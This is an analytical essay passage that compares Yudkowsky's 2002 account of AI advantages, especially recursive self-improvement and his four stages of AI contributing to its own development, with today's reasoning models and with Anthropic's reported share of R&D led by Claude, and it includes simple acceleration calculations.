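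Shojaee's group had excluded tools on purpose. It compares a model using code to a student using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to test understanding. That's a fair reason for the experiment's design, but it counts less against the 2002 claim, which was about what a mind could do once programs became part of it. Today's models only partly meet that condition, because they send code to a separate program and read the result as text, while Yudkowsky pictured something closer to a new kind of perception.

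Laboratories also turn slow thinking into faster thinking through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's output. DeepSeek did this with R1's chains. The resulting small models are cheaper to run, but they still write out long chains, so their deliberation has not become automatic. The two in Ku's study got only a little over half of the new LSAT questions right.

Reinforcement learning makes part of a model's deliberation automatic. After training, the model tends to go straight to approaches that it once needed many chains of thought to find. But developers choose the problems and start the training, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would itself have shifted work between slow and fast processes as it thought.

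### Thinking that improves the thinker

Yudkowsky considered recursive self-improvement the most important advantage. He divided any improving process into an improver and the material it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, progress in the material makes further progress easier, but the improver stays the same. His main example is human culture, where knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge and has grown exponentially with essentially the same brains. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the material make the improver more intelligent, and he knew of no example of this in nature.

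Training a reasoning model is mostly weak self-improvement in this sense. As the model gets better, it succeeds on problems it used to fail, which gives it new chains of reasoning to learn from. But people wrote the training algorithm, and neither it nor the answer checker improves as the model does. For this to become strong self-improvement, the model would have to improve the training method, the architecture or the code, and then use the intelligence it gained to improve them again.

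Yudkowsky expected this to happen by degrees, and described four stages in the balance between programmers and AI.

1. The AI makes only the kind of optimisation that a compiler makes.
2. It understands and improves a few components, but this doesn't noticeably speed up the work.
3. It makes a significant contribution and may have taken over much of the work, but overall progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity.
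4. It makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time.

He mentioned the obvious next stages, in which the AI equals and then overtakes its programmers, but left them off the list because the field considered the subject taboo.

The most specific recent figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic measured this itself, using its own models to make the ratings, and the work takes place under human supervision. Taken at face value, the figure rules out the first two stages and fits the third. It can't show whether Anthropic has reached the fourth, because that depends on what kind of improvements Claude comes up with, and the figure measures only its share of the work.

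A share of the work isn't a measure of acceleration either. Suppose the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time at all, and everything else took as long as before. Research would then go

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. To double the pace in this way, the share would have to reach 50 per cent. The real effect could be smaller, since supervising Claude takes time, or larger, if Claude does useful work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

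For Yudkowsky, the decisive question was how much further improvement each improvement sets off. He compared it to a row of dominoes, where the size of the first one matters less than the spacing of the rest. If every gain leads to another that is a fraction $f$ of its size, the total is

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

times the original gain. With $f = 0.5$, the chain of improvements doubles the first one and then dies out. If $f$ reaches 1, the total has no limit until something outside the process, such as a shortage of chips, brings $f$ down again. Claude could lead most of Anthropic's research while $f$ remained small, if good ideas were getting harder to find. It could also lead a modest share that happened to include the few discoveries on which everything else depends.
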